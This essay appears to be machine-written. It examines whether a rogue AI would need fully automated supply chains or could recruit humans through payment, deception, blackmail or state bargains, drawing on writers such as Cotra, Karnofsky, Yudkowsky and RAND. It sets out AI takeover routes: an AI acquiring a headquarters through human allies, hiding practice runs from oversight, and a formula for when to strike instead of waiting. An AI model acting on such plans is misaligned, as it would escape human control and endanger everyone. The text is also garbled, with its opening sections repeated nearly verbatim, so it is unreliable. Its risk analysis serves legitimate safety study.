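# Does a rogue AI need a fully automated supply chain, or could recruited humans fill the gaps?

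## What an AI needs from the physical world

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues its own aims against the will of the people responsible for it. It would still run on chips in buildings that use a great deal of power, and people build, run and repair nearly all of that equipment. People can therefore switch the AI off, seize its assets or withhold what it needs. This ability is called human leverage, and writers on AI risk disagree about how long it would last. Some think an AI will depend on humanity until robots can do every job that keeps it running. Others think it could escape human control much earlier by getting enough people to do the jobs robots can't.

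### The supply loop

The supply loop is all the work that keeps an AI running and lets it grow. It starts with the data centre. Electricians, pipefitters, welders and air-conditioning specialists build it, then technicians replace failed servers and maintain the cooling and backup power. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study of this labour market by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats skilled labour as a constraint on the American AI build-out, alongside chips, capital and electricity.

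The data centre also depends on the grid, where operators run the power stations and line crews repair the wires. Many parts in both the grid and the data centre break, so workers elsewhere have to manufacture replacement pumps, breakers and transformers, and others have to install them.

The chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU (the type of processor that runs most large AI models) lasts about five to seven years. New ones come from chip factories, known as fabs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots and self-driving cars, discusses fabs in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He guesses that fabs have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain because machines fail at night and somebody has to know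 which settings a particular machine needs.

A fab buys its machines from a small number of specialist firms, whose engineers assemble, install and maintain them. The best known is ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Further back in the chain, miners and refinery workers supply the copper, rare metals and very pure quartz that chip making requires. Globaia's map of the whole chain shows about 400 sites, including Veldhoven and the quartz-mining town of Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Location matters because mine work has to be done at the mine. In Lee's example, machines do 99% of a task at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

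Robots, the last stage, are both a product of the loop and the only labour that could replace people in it. People currently build and repair them and fetch things for them. Lee describes a typical arrangement in which a cheap specialised robot does 90% of a job and a human sets the box of parts down beside it. Cotra says manufacturers already produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but she and Lee agree that these aren't very useful yet. They disagree about whether the main limitation is the robots' intelligence or their hands, joints and durability.

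These stages supply one another in a loop. A robot needs chips, the fab that makes them needs power, the power station needs spare parts, and the factory that makes those parts needs people or robots to repair its machines.

### Closed and partly closed loops

A supply loop is closed when no stage needs human labour or knowledge. The clearest thinking about what closure requires comes from space engineering. In the summer of 1980, NASA convened a study at the University of Santa Clara, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). One team designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", mine the soil around it, and build more of itself, but NASA never funded it. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the study's leaders had meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication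 until NASA's administrator came in the third week and insisted on it.

The team's test for closure was whether the factory could make every part of itself, down to the last bearing. If it cannot make even one item, it cannot fully replicate itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper from Carleton University, defines full closure as making every component and also every tool that the components require. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume divides the requirement into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to work materials in all the necessary ways, generate enough power of the right kind, and direct its own operations. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

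Closure is possible in principle, even though every machine needs other machines to make it, and those need others again. The team gave a condition for it based on averages. Suppose that making each part on the list requires, on average, *r* further parts that are not yet on the list. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. If *r* is below 1, the list converges, and a design that starts with *N* parts ends up with *N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + …, which is *N*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5 the list doubles, and with *r* at 0.9 it grows tenfold. The existing industrial economy proves that closure can be achieved, since the machines that make all other machines are themselves among the machines it makes. But that economy includes people, and it is very large. The team said that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. As far as I can tell from the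 later debate, this is still the most important gap.

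## What an AI needs from the physical world

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues its own aims against the will of the people responsible for it. It would still run on chips, in buildings that use a great deal of power, and people build, run and repair nearly all of that equipment. People can therefore switch it off, seize its assets or withhold what it needs. This ability is called human leverage, and writers on AI risk disagree about how long it would last. Some think an AI stays dependent on humanity until robots can do every job that keeps it running. Others think it could escape human control much earlier by getting enough people to do the jobs robots can't.

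### The supply loop

The supply loop is all the work that keeps an AI running and lets it grow. It starts with the data centre. Electricians, pipefitters, welders and air-conditioning specialists are needed to build it, and technicians then replace failed servers and maintain the cooling and backup power. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study of this labour market by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats skilled labour as a constraint on the American AI build-out, alongside chips, capital and electricity.

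The data centre depends on the electric grid, where operators run the power stations and line crews repair the wires. Both the grid and the data centre contain many parts that break, so workers elsewhere have to manufacture replacement pumps, breakers and transformers, and others have to install them.

The chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU (the type of processor that runs most large AI models) lasts about five to seven years. New ones come from chip factories, known as fabs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, discusses fab work in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lee guesses that fabs have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain because machines sometimes need fixing and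 somebody has to know which settings a particular machine needs.

A fab buys its machines from a small number of specialist firms, whose engineers assemble, install and service them. The best known is ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Miners and refinery workers supply the copper, rare metals and very pure quartz that chip making requires. Globaia's map of the whole chain plots about 400 sites and highlights Veldhoven and the quartz-mining town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Lee points out that if the supply chain needs something from a mine in Chile, and machines there can do only 99% of a task, somebody has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1%.

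Robots are both a product of the production loop and the only labour that could replace people throughout it. At present, people build them, repair them and fetch things for them. Lee thinks that, typically, a cheap specialised robot does 90% of a job while a human sets the box of parts down beside it. Cotra says manufacturers already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but that these aren't very useful yet. She suspects that their brains limit them more than their bodies do, while Lee points to their hands, battery life and repair costs.

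These stages form a loop because each supplies the others. A robot needs chips, the fab that makes them needs power, the power station needs spare parts, and the factory that makes those parts needs people or robots to repair its machines.

### Closed and partly closed loops

A closed loop is a supply loop in which no stage needs human labour or knowledge. Space engineers worked out what closure requires long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the summer of 1980, NASA convened a study at the University of Santa Clara, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). One of its teams designed a factory, which NASA never funded, that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", mine the surrounding soil, and build more of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts that the study's leaders had meant to avoid the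 controversial subject of full self-replication, until NASA's administrator joined the discussions in the third week and insisted on it.

The NASA team's test for closure was whether the factory could make every part of itself, down to the last bearing. If even one part is missing from its output, the factory cannot fully replicate itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper from Carleton University, extends full closure to include every tool that the components require. The NASA team divided its own requirement into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to work materials in all the necessary ways, generate enough power of the right kind, and direct its own operations. It must also make enough of each part, and quickly enough.

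Closure is possible in principle, even though every machine needs other machines to make it, and those need others again. The team's condition was that making each part on the list must require, on average, fewer than one further part that is not yet on the list. Call that average *r*. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. If *r* is below 1, a design that starts with *N* parts ends up with *N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + …, which is *N*/(1 − *r*). The list doubles if *r* is 0.5 and grows tenfold if *r* is 0.9. The existing industrial economy already makes all the machines that it uses to make machines, but it is very large and has people in it. The team admitted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. More than forty years later, Cotra was still asking for someone to map how many bodies, machines and power plants an AI population needs.

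A factory with partial closure makes most of what it needs and imports the rest. Earlier studies of space manufacturing estimated that factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, but these factories made products and did not copy themselves. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10% "vitamin parts". These are light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of useful output. Getting past 90% closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Full closure, with the factory supplying everything it needs, took 45 kilograms for a design built from 18 chemical elements and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry. A designer might therefore stop short of full closure, since the last few per cent required by far the most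 soil, but the amount depended heavily on the design. An AI trying to close its own supply loop might do better to simplify its hardware than to automate today's industry as it stands.

An AI would need human work much as NASA's lunar factory would need imported parts. The AI could supply much of the planning and control that the NASA team thought might have to come from Earth, but it would lack a way to do the physical work. The NASA percentages are a poor guide to how much human help it would need, because they measure mass. A part that weighs almost nothing can stop replication altogether, just as a supply chain that is 99% automated stops if nobody does the other 1%. The lunar factory could also import its microchips, whereas an AI has to reproduce the chips it runs on.

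Plans for automated factories tend to keep some human staff. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open an "unmanned" factory in which robots would build other robots, with 100 supervisory staff. The NASA team conceded that even a lunar base able to run itself might be uneconomical without a few humans on site to deal with unforeseen problems.

### Self-sufficiency and adequacy

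Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, uses the closed loop as a milestone for AI. She defines a self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with its chips, factories, power stations and robots, such that if every human died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". She thinks this will more likely than not be achieved within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. The definition depends on what is already in place as well as on what AI systems are able to do. If they could run power stations through robots but people were still doing that work, the population would not count as self-sufficient, because it might struggle to build the robots in time if those people died.

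In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also defines three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy. Adequacy is the first point at which machines alone produce anything at all. Farming has not reached it. She argues that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and harvesters, and by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. A sector can therefore depend almost entirely on its machines and still be unable to do without people.

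AIs reach parity in a sector when removing them would slow it down more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed it up. Computers have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse. The sector that matters for human leverage is what Cotra calls AI production, meaning the whole stack of chips, fabs, equipment makers and power plants.

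Adequacy in AI production would not by itself make an AI self-sufficient. If chips last five to seven years, between a seventh and a fifth of them need replacing every year. Machines that made chips more slowly than that would still pass the adequacy test, but the AI population would shrink. If they made chips faster than that but had not reached supremacy, people would still be useful to the AI, and withholding their work would slow it down but no longer threaten its survival.

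### Staying on, growing, and outliving humanity

How much of the supply chain a rogue AI needs depends on what it is trying to do. Freitas and Zachary similarly distinguished between repair, growth (adding mass) and replication (making a complete copy) for their lunar factory.

To stay switched on, an AI mostly needs its existing hardware kept in repair. It needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and someone to fit them, but it can go for a while without new chips. The buffer is how long an AI can keep running on existing equipment, fuel and spares after an input is cut off. It varies by input, and a data centre that loses power has far less time than one that can no longer buy GPUs.

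Cotra notes that AI systems could at first multiply without new hardware, by making their code more efficient or by distilling themselves into smaller models that need less computing power. Once those savings run out, they need more chips, buildings and power to keep growing. They would not necessarily need to control the production of these things. AI systems with money can buy or rent them, as any company does, while the ordinary economy is running and will sell to them.

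To outlive humanity, an AI would need a whole supply chain that runs without people, from mines to machine shops. It would also need to find substitutes when a material runs short and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Outliving humanity is the only aim considered here that requires full automation by definition. Cotra says AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

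### Getting people to help

Until the supply chain is fully automated, humans will still have to do the jobs in it that machines cannot. There are four ways an AI might recruit humans to do physical or legal work for it.

A rogue AI might pay people to help it. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AI systems that earn money by trading on financial markets and use it to acquire property and servers. The AI might also deceive people, so that a technician believes a work order came from the company, or a company believes its servers are busy with its own projects. It might coerce them through blackmail or other threats. Some people might help willingly, knowing that they are helping a rogue AI, perhaps because it has promised to treat its allies well once it is in charge. A single operation could combine several of these methods. In Karnofsky's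 scenario, a human ally holds the legal title to the AI's headquarters, which makes it much harder for the authorities to see that anything is wrong.

AI Impacts raises the same possibility but is more skeptical of it. To keep the whole supply chain going this way, an AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people across the world, which seems much harder than persuading a small group of its own choosing. Both sides agree that an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running too. They disagree about whether humans keep their leverage until machines take over all the remaining human tasks, or lose it earlier, once an AI can find and keep enough people to do them.

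## The case that only full automation frees an AI from humans

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warned that losing a conflict with a very capable AI might look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in a post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that the AI would probably lose that conflict too. (TAI stands for transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The argument goes like this:

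1. An AI runs on equipment that needs electricity, repairs and replacement, and people do many of the essential jobs.
2. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would do those jobs, and the AI would stop running as its equipment failed.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would avoid killing people before it could do their jobs itself.
4. It could not be confident of doing those jobs until it had tried them.
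5. People would find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than to notice that it was lying about its aims.

AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone early would be a kind of murder-suicide and a poor route to lasting power. The broader view, that an AI stays dependent on humanity until robots can do everything, also assumes that as long as the AI needs people's work, they can stop it by withholding that work. AI Impacts doesn't argue for this assumption, since its post is about what an AI would choose to do.

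Step 4 relies on the difference between having a capable body and having a skill. AI Impacts points out that most people have fully capable hands but still find particular manual skills hard to learn. Robots with equally good hands would greatly reduce the AI's risk, but they wouldn't give it the skills of chip engineers, who learn much of their trade through apprenticeship.

Step 3 limits the argument to an AI that cares about the distant future. AI Impacts accepts this, and adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. That seems right, but such an AI might still have some reason to do so, and the post mentions that some humans kill others and then themselves.

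One commenter on the post wrote that an AI obviously needs people for more than zero days, and thought the post had missed the interesting question of how many more. Answering it would require imagining being the AI and trying to solve its problems. The commenter thought AI Impacts hadn't done this and had overlooked obvious partial solutions as a result.

### Control of its own reproduction

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith describes what an AI would have to control before it could do without people: mining and refining, chip fabrication, data-centre construction and robot manufacturing. It would then control its own reproduction, as humans have always controlled theirs, and could get rid of humanity without endangering its own future. Smith compares this to what European settlers did to Native American civilisation.

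Smith doesn't think it will happen soon. Robotics is still fairly rudimentary, and he expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world for years. He also thinks AI needs changes to its algorithms, such as a long memory, before it can survive permanently on its own. Even a fully robotic supply loop would therefore depend on humans if the AI running it still needed human researchers to keep the AI working. He also expects an AI that advanced to see peaceful coexistence as a better option than genocide, so he thinks a closed loop would make extermination possible but not necessarily likely.

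Smith worries more about dangers that don't require a fully automated supply chain. One is that AI comes to write all the software in tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines, and then that software stops working. He thinks people would begin to starve within a few weeks. An AI that planned far ahead would have a reason to avoid causing this, since its own maintainers would starve too, but a malfunctioning AI might cause it anyway. Smith's greatest fear is a human terrorist who uses AI to design and release engineered viruses. That AI wouldn't be rogue in the sense used here, because it would be serving the terrorist's aim. The terrorist also wouldn't care whether the data centres kept running afterwards, so the AI's dependence on people wouldn't deter the attack.

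Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* goes further than Smith, arguing that even a closed loop could fail without people. Since each part of the loop needs the others, there might be no working machine to restart it if everything stopped at once. The article's example is a solar storm like the Carrington Event, which disrupted telegraph networks in 1859. Such a storm would harm electronics far more than people. The article cites an estimate of 3% to 10.3% for the chance of a comparable storm in any ten years, and puts the chance over several centuries at close to 100%. Only the higher estimate supports that figure. Over 300 years, 10.3% per decade gives about 96%, but 3% gives about 60%. An AI could also prepare by keeping spare robots and chips unplugged and shielded. So the risk gives an AI some reason to keep people as a backup, but it doesn't show that an AI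 could never do without them.

### Keeping the skilled workers

An AI might avoid the problem by keeping the skilled workers alive and enslaving them, or persuading them perfectly, until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all of the relevant people, not just a small group of its choosing. An AI could recruit accomplices for a single crime from the most persuadable people in the world, but to get chips it has to deal with whoever knows how to make them. Those people work for a few key companies at each step of the supply chain, in different countries, and may not share an ideology.

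I think this is the weakest part of the post. It shows that the task is hard but doesn't show that an AI couldn't do it. It also seems to assume that the AI has to win over every worker. But these workers already cooperate, mostly without knowing one another, because their employers pay them. An AI wouldn't need to persuade an engineer at ASML of anything if she kept going to work and customers kept placing orders. It would need to persuade her if she knew she was working for a rogue AI and objected. AI Impacts' answer is therefore much stronger against an AI that is already openly hostile than against one that has left the ordinary economy running.

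### Would people notice the practice runs?

The claim that people would notice an AI testing its skills is more convincing. Even an AI that hid its intentions by behaving well would probably struggle to hide a chip factory, because the building is large and receives many deliveries.

Timothy B. Lee made a similar point about weapons in the comments under one of his articles at Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers trying to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would get suspicious about what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the AI built on a deserted island, it would need ports and airports first, and the American government would probably notice the shipments. Small workshops around the world might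 be easier to hide, but Lee thinks they would mostly produce small arms, which aren't enough to win a global war. A secret mine or fab would face many of the same difficulties.

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that people would see a conventional robotic infrastructure and attack it before the AI finished it. Partly for this reason, some extinction scenarios involve nanotechnology, meaning microscopic self-copying machines whose numbers could grow quickly out of sight. If that technology is possible, an AI might never need to reproduce today's mines and fabs, and much of the argument that it depends on humans would fail. In a discussion of *One does not simply replace the humans*, one participant suggests that the machines could spread too fast for people to suppress, even if noticed early.

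The forum post also describes a route without nanotechnology. The AI takes over one country through human puppets, then builds its robots there, perhaps underground, in about a year. The author doesn't explain where that estimate comes from. A year seems very short, because the same post has the infrastructure growing to a size comparable to the whole world economy.

However, an AI may be able to do most of its practising in the open, as paid work for customers. AI Impacts worries that people might ask an AI to design von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. Asking an AI to run a fab with fewer staff sounds much less dangerous, and it would teach the AI more about making chips. Smith expects economic pressure to take humans out of the loop wherever possible. If mining, chip and power companies all automate their operations,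 a rogue AI that did this work, or could see the results, would learn which jobs machines can do.

An AI still wouldn't get to test the whole supply chain with no people in it. A chip maker has good reasons to automate its own factory, but no reason to find out what happens when its suppliers' repair crews all disappear too. The AI would have the least evidence about the gaps between companies, and deliberately filling those gaps is the kind of test people would be most likely to notice.

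### RAND's four requirements

RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, came to the question of AI's dependence on humans while studying whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

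Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, but couldn't rule out extinction by a pathogen. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth, so the AI would also have to find and kill isolated communities. The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though the team wasn't sure what part AI would play.

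The resulting report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), lists four things an AI would need, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* sets out:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems (machinery that computers control)
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
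- the ability to persuade or deceive humans so that they take actions for it and don't detect it

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of these would fail.

AI Impacts thinks an AI would wait because it would die after killing everyone, whereas RAND bases its third requirement on the AI dying before it had finished. In the pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, leaving the survivors safe from it. This protects people even from an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, a case that AI Impacts leaves open. A speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, similarly expects AI to become superintelligent before it can sustain itself, so that if it brought down civilisation, it would die out and some humans would survive.

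The third requirement, survival without maintainers, doesn't fit the climate scenario very well. The AI would make the gases while people were still running the chemical plants, and the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the heating would continue after the last data centre failed. The Sociable reports the minimum capabilities for this scenario as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, which leaves out the third requirement. Vermeer's claim that an AI would need all four things may therefore be too strong.

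RAND's study also partly supports both sides of the debate about dependence, because the AI it describes must persuade or deceive people and also survive without them. In the pathogen scenario, the AI can act on the physical world through either human helpers or generally capable robots. People can therefore do the robots' work at first, and the AI has to manage without them only after its attack has killed them.

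Some sceptics have found the study more reassuring than it is. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (September 2026) reports that RAND's researchers said extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. In his own article, Vermeer is more cautious and writes that it is not absurd to think AI could one day kill everyone. The column also quotes his complaint that predictions of extinction are "prophecies" based on untestable assumptions. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to reassuring predictions, such as those that rest on the untested assumption that a rogue AI would wait until it could replace everyone.

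### Killing everyone and taking control

None of this shows that an AI couldn't take control. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues, like Cotra, that an AI could rule the world while still depending on people, in this case by enslaving them. It would need independent robots only to rule a world with no people in it. AI Impacts' argument is about ruling without people, and it gives a far-sighted AI a reason to keep people alive and working, which the AI could do while ruling them.

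The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

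The 0.01% figure is a misleading measure of what an AI would need, because Germany had an army in the Netherlands and needed soldiers and officials to hold the country after the surrender. An AI would need something to do their work. But the example does show that an occupier can control people it depends on, since the Germans relied on Dutch farmers, railway workers and clerks and still stayed in charge.

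Other researchers define loss of control without mentioning self-sufficiency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, describes it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as separate from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) is an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked with Alvin Moon, the mathematician on Vermeer's team, to model how AI could erode human agency over time. An AI could erode human agency in this way while people still ran every power station.

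The best counterargument is that an AI in this position would be vulnerable, because it would need a constant supply of electricity and people could attack the grid or the data centres. An essay in Noema similarly argues that a rogue AI would face many physical limits that give people natural points to intervene.

How useful this vulnerability is depends on whether people could act together to exploit it, and on how much doing so would harm them. People also rely on the grid, so if Smith is right that a few weeks without farm machinery would bring hunger, cutting the power everywhere would be a dangerous way to fight an AI. Switching off one company's data centres would do much less harm, but that only works while people know where the AI is running and still control the switch.

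### Closing the loop later

Another reply is that the AI does need a closed loop, but not immediately. On the day it gets rid of people, it only has to be confident that it can build a working chip industry before its existing chips wear out. Refuelling power stations could wait for a while if most other users of electricity had gone. The AI could also take over the fuel, metal and spare parts that people no longer needed.

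AI Impacts says that an AI would be taking an unacceptable gamble if it killed everyone before it had fully automated its supply chain. But waiting is also risky, because people might discover the AI and shut it down, or somebody might launch a rival AI with different goals.

Suppose an AI cares only about its long-term survival. Let *w* be the probability that, if it waits, it reaches a closed loop before people or a rival stop it. Let *s* be the probability that, if it strikes now, the attack works and it closes the loop in time. It should strike now if *s* is greater than *w*. If *s* is 10%, the AI should wait when *w* is 90%, as AI Impacts expects, but strike when *w* is 5%, even though it will probably die.

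So an AI might attack before full automation. As companies install more capable robots, *s* rises, and it could overtake *w* while people still do important jobs. Better monitoring makes a successful attack less likely, but it also lowers the AI's chance of surviving if it waits. Monitoring that catches AIs without preventing attacks could therefore make an early strike more attractive.

For now *s* looks very low, because the AI would need several things to go right at once. Its attack would have to leave the power stations and factories intact, which rules out a large nuclear war, and leave any survivors unable to sabotage them. The AI would also need enough robots from the first day to handle urgent repairs, since a cooling system could break before a factory could supply more robots. RAND has warned elsewhere that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving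 a hostile AI, but many of them might be designed for warehouses or homes and be unable to repair a transformer.

The robots would then have to multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI starts with ten thousand useful robots, needs ten million to run the whole supply chain, and has five years before too many of its chips fail. The number of robots would have to grow a thousandfold, which means doubling about every six months. The same robots would also be doing the repairs, and every new one would need chips from the existing stock until the AI could make more. If the AI started with a million robots, the number would only have to double about every year and a half. The AI's confidence therefore depends heavily on how many capable robots people have already built for it.

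A rogue AI acting alone would also need to be confident in skills it had never used without human help, and it would have nobody to ask when something failed. An AI that could get people to keep working for it would be in a much better position, because it could rely on their labour while it built and tested machines to replace them.

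## The case that recruited humans could fill the gaps

A rogue AI that still needs human workers might be able to recruit them. Writers who take this possibility seriously make two claims that are easy to confuse. The bridge claim is that people would do the tasks the AI still needed humans for until robots could replace them. The standing claim is that an AI could rule for a long time while still needing human workers.

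An AI that relies on people only until robots can replace them fails if those people stop it, or stop working, before the robots are ready. An AI that rules over human workers indefinitely can manage without the robots, but it has to keep those workers from ever using their leverage.

### One helper

A rogue AI might need recruited humans for only a very short time. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) responds to the objection that an AI can act on the world only as fast as it can order human hands to work. He compares a fast-thinking AI that relies on people to a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through very slow alien tentacles. He argues that such a civilisation would put all its creativity into finding the shortest route to faster hands of its own.

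In Yudkowsky's example, the AI needs only one person. It uses money, blackmail or deception to get them to do a small physical job, and the result lets it start building molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week, so he expected it to find a better plan than his, and to switch to another if people blocked one.

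An AI might be superhumanly good at persuading people as well as at chess and mathematics, because social skills also come from the brain. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) called it a mistake to picture a very intelligent machine as merely bookish, as people tend to do.

In a podcast question-and-answer session, published as *Transcript*, a listener later objected that even in Yudkowsky's own doomsday scenario, the AI relied on people to make its weapon. The listener called this a "pretty huge hole" in the argument. Yudkowsky began his reply by asking the listener to imagine a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, connected to the internet and thinking at 10,000 times human speed.

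That much intelligence would help the AI find a helper and decide what to ask for. But one helper is enough only if nanotechnology then does everything else. Without nanotechnology, the AI would still need the whole supply loop after the helper finished one small job.

### An AI headquarters

In a 2022 essay for Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer, but not nanotechnology or superhuman intelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky puts training at 10³⁰ operations and running one copy at 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running roughly 300 million copies for a year. That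 is over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

These AIs would have no bodies, and most of them would run at a few large server sites. If they were obviously hostile, people could attack the sites or switch them off. Karnofsky therefore imagines the AIs mostly behaving themselves while they acquire an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might do it like this:

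1. The AIs recruit some human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises.
2. They give the allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money.
3. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names.
4. The AIs at the headquarters earn more money and spend it on computing power, land and factories.
5. They recruit more people, and get manufacturers (who may not know who the customer is) to build robots that the AIs can take over later.
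6. They gather enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky thinks that a world that deliberately ran very few AIs could face the same danger from just one. That AI would hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit a few people. The operation might look like a group of traders renting servers. The AI might not need an ally for every purchase, since it can sign contracts digitally and send the money itself.

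Karnofsky offers this as a speculative example of how things might go. It involves surprisingly little recruitment. The human allies sign leases, hold property and keep secrets. The AIs buy chips rather than recruiting people to make them, and the chipmakers never learn who the chips are for.

The sixth step is the least convincing. Weapons might stop a government from bombing the headquarters, but they wouldn't make anyone sell to the AI. North Korea has had nuclear weapons for about twenty years and still can't freely buy advanced chips. An AI under a similar embargo would have only its existing processors and the spare parts it had stored. It would have to finish its robots before the parts ran out, or get supplies by smuggling or extortion.

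### Paying, tricking and asking

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that, by default, people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page of the book's online supplement, repeats the methods from the 2008 chapter and adds that an AI could just ask its users for help.

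Yudkowsky and Soares point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They also note that when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that often flattered its users, large numbers of those users demanded its return. GPT-4o hadn't been trying to win supporters, and an AI that did try might do much better.

Both examples show people acting on behalf of someone or something that can only send messages, but neither involves anything like industrial work. A crime boss has usually built his organisation before he goes to prison, and members who disobey him can expect violence from the others. A rogue AI would have to build that organisation from a distance. GPT-4o's users were asking for something they enjoyed, which is much easier than maintaining a substation. Language models have also brought people together in person, once by accident for a Halloween parade that didn't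 exist, but going to a parade is also unlike doing a job.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need industrial workers, only a couple of assistants with access to the right laboratory. This again assumes that some new technology would do the rest of the work. Alternatively, they think, it could take over robots. They expect companies to put AIs in charge of fleets of robots, so the longer AIs take to become very capable, the more robots there will be to take over.

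### Bargains with states

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how an AI takeover might work in practice. Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay, described recruitment on a much larger scale.

Shulman thinks an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and hire people for particular jobs, but that tens of billions of dollars wouldn't be enough to build a nation-scale military. The AI might get much more by dealing with governments, especially those that had fallen behind in AI. A government would provide buildings, server farms and workers to build robots. In return, the AI would provide technology that helped the country catch up, perhaps starting with something whose value was easy to check. It could also warn each government that a rival might accept the deal instead.

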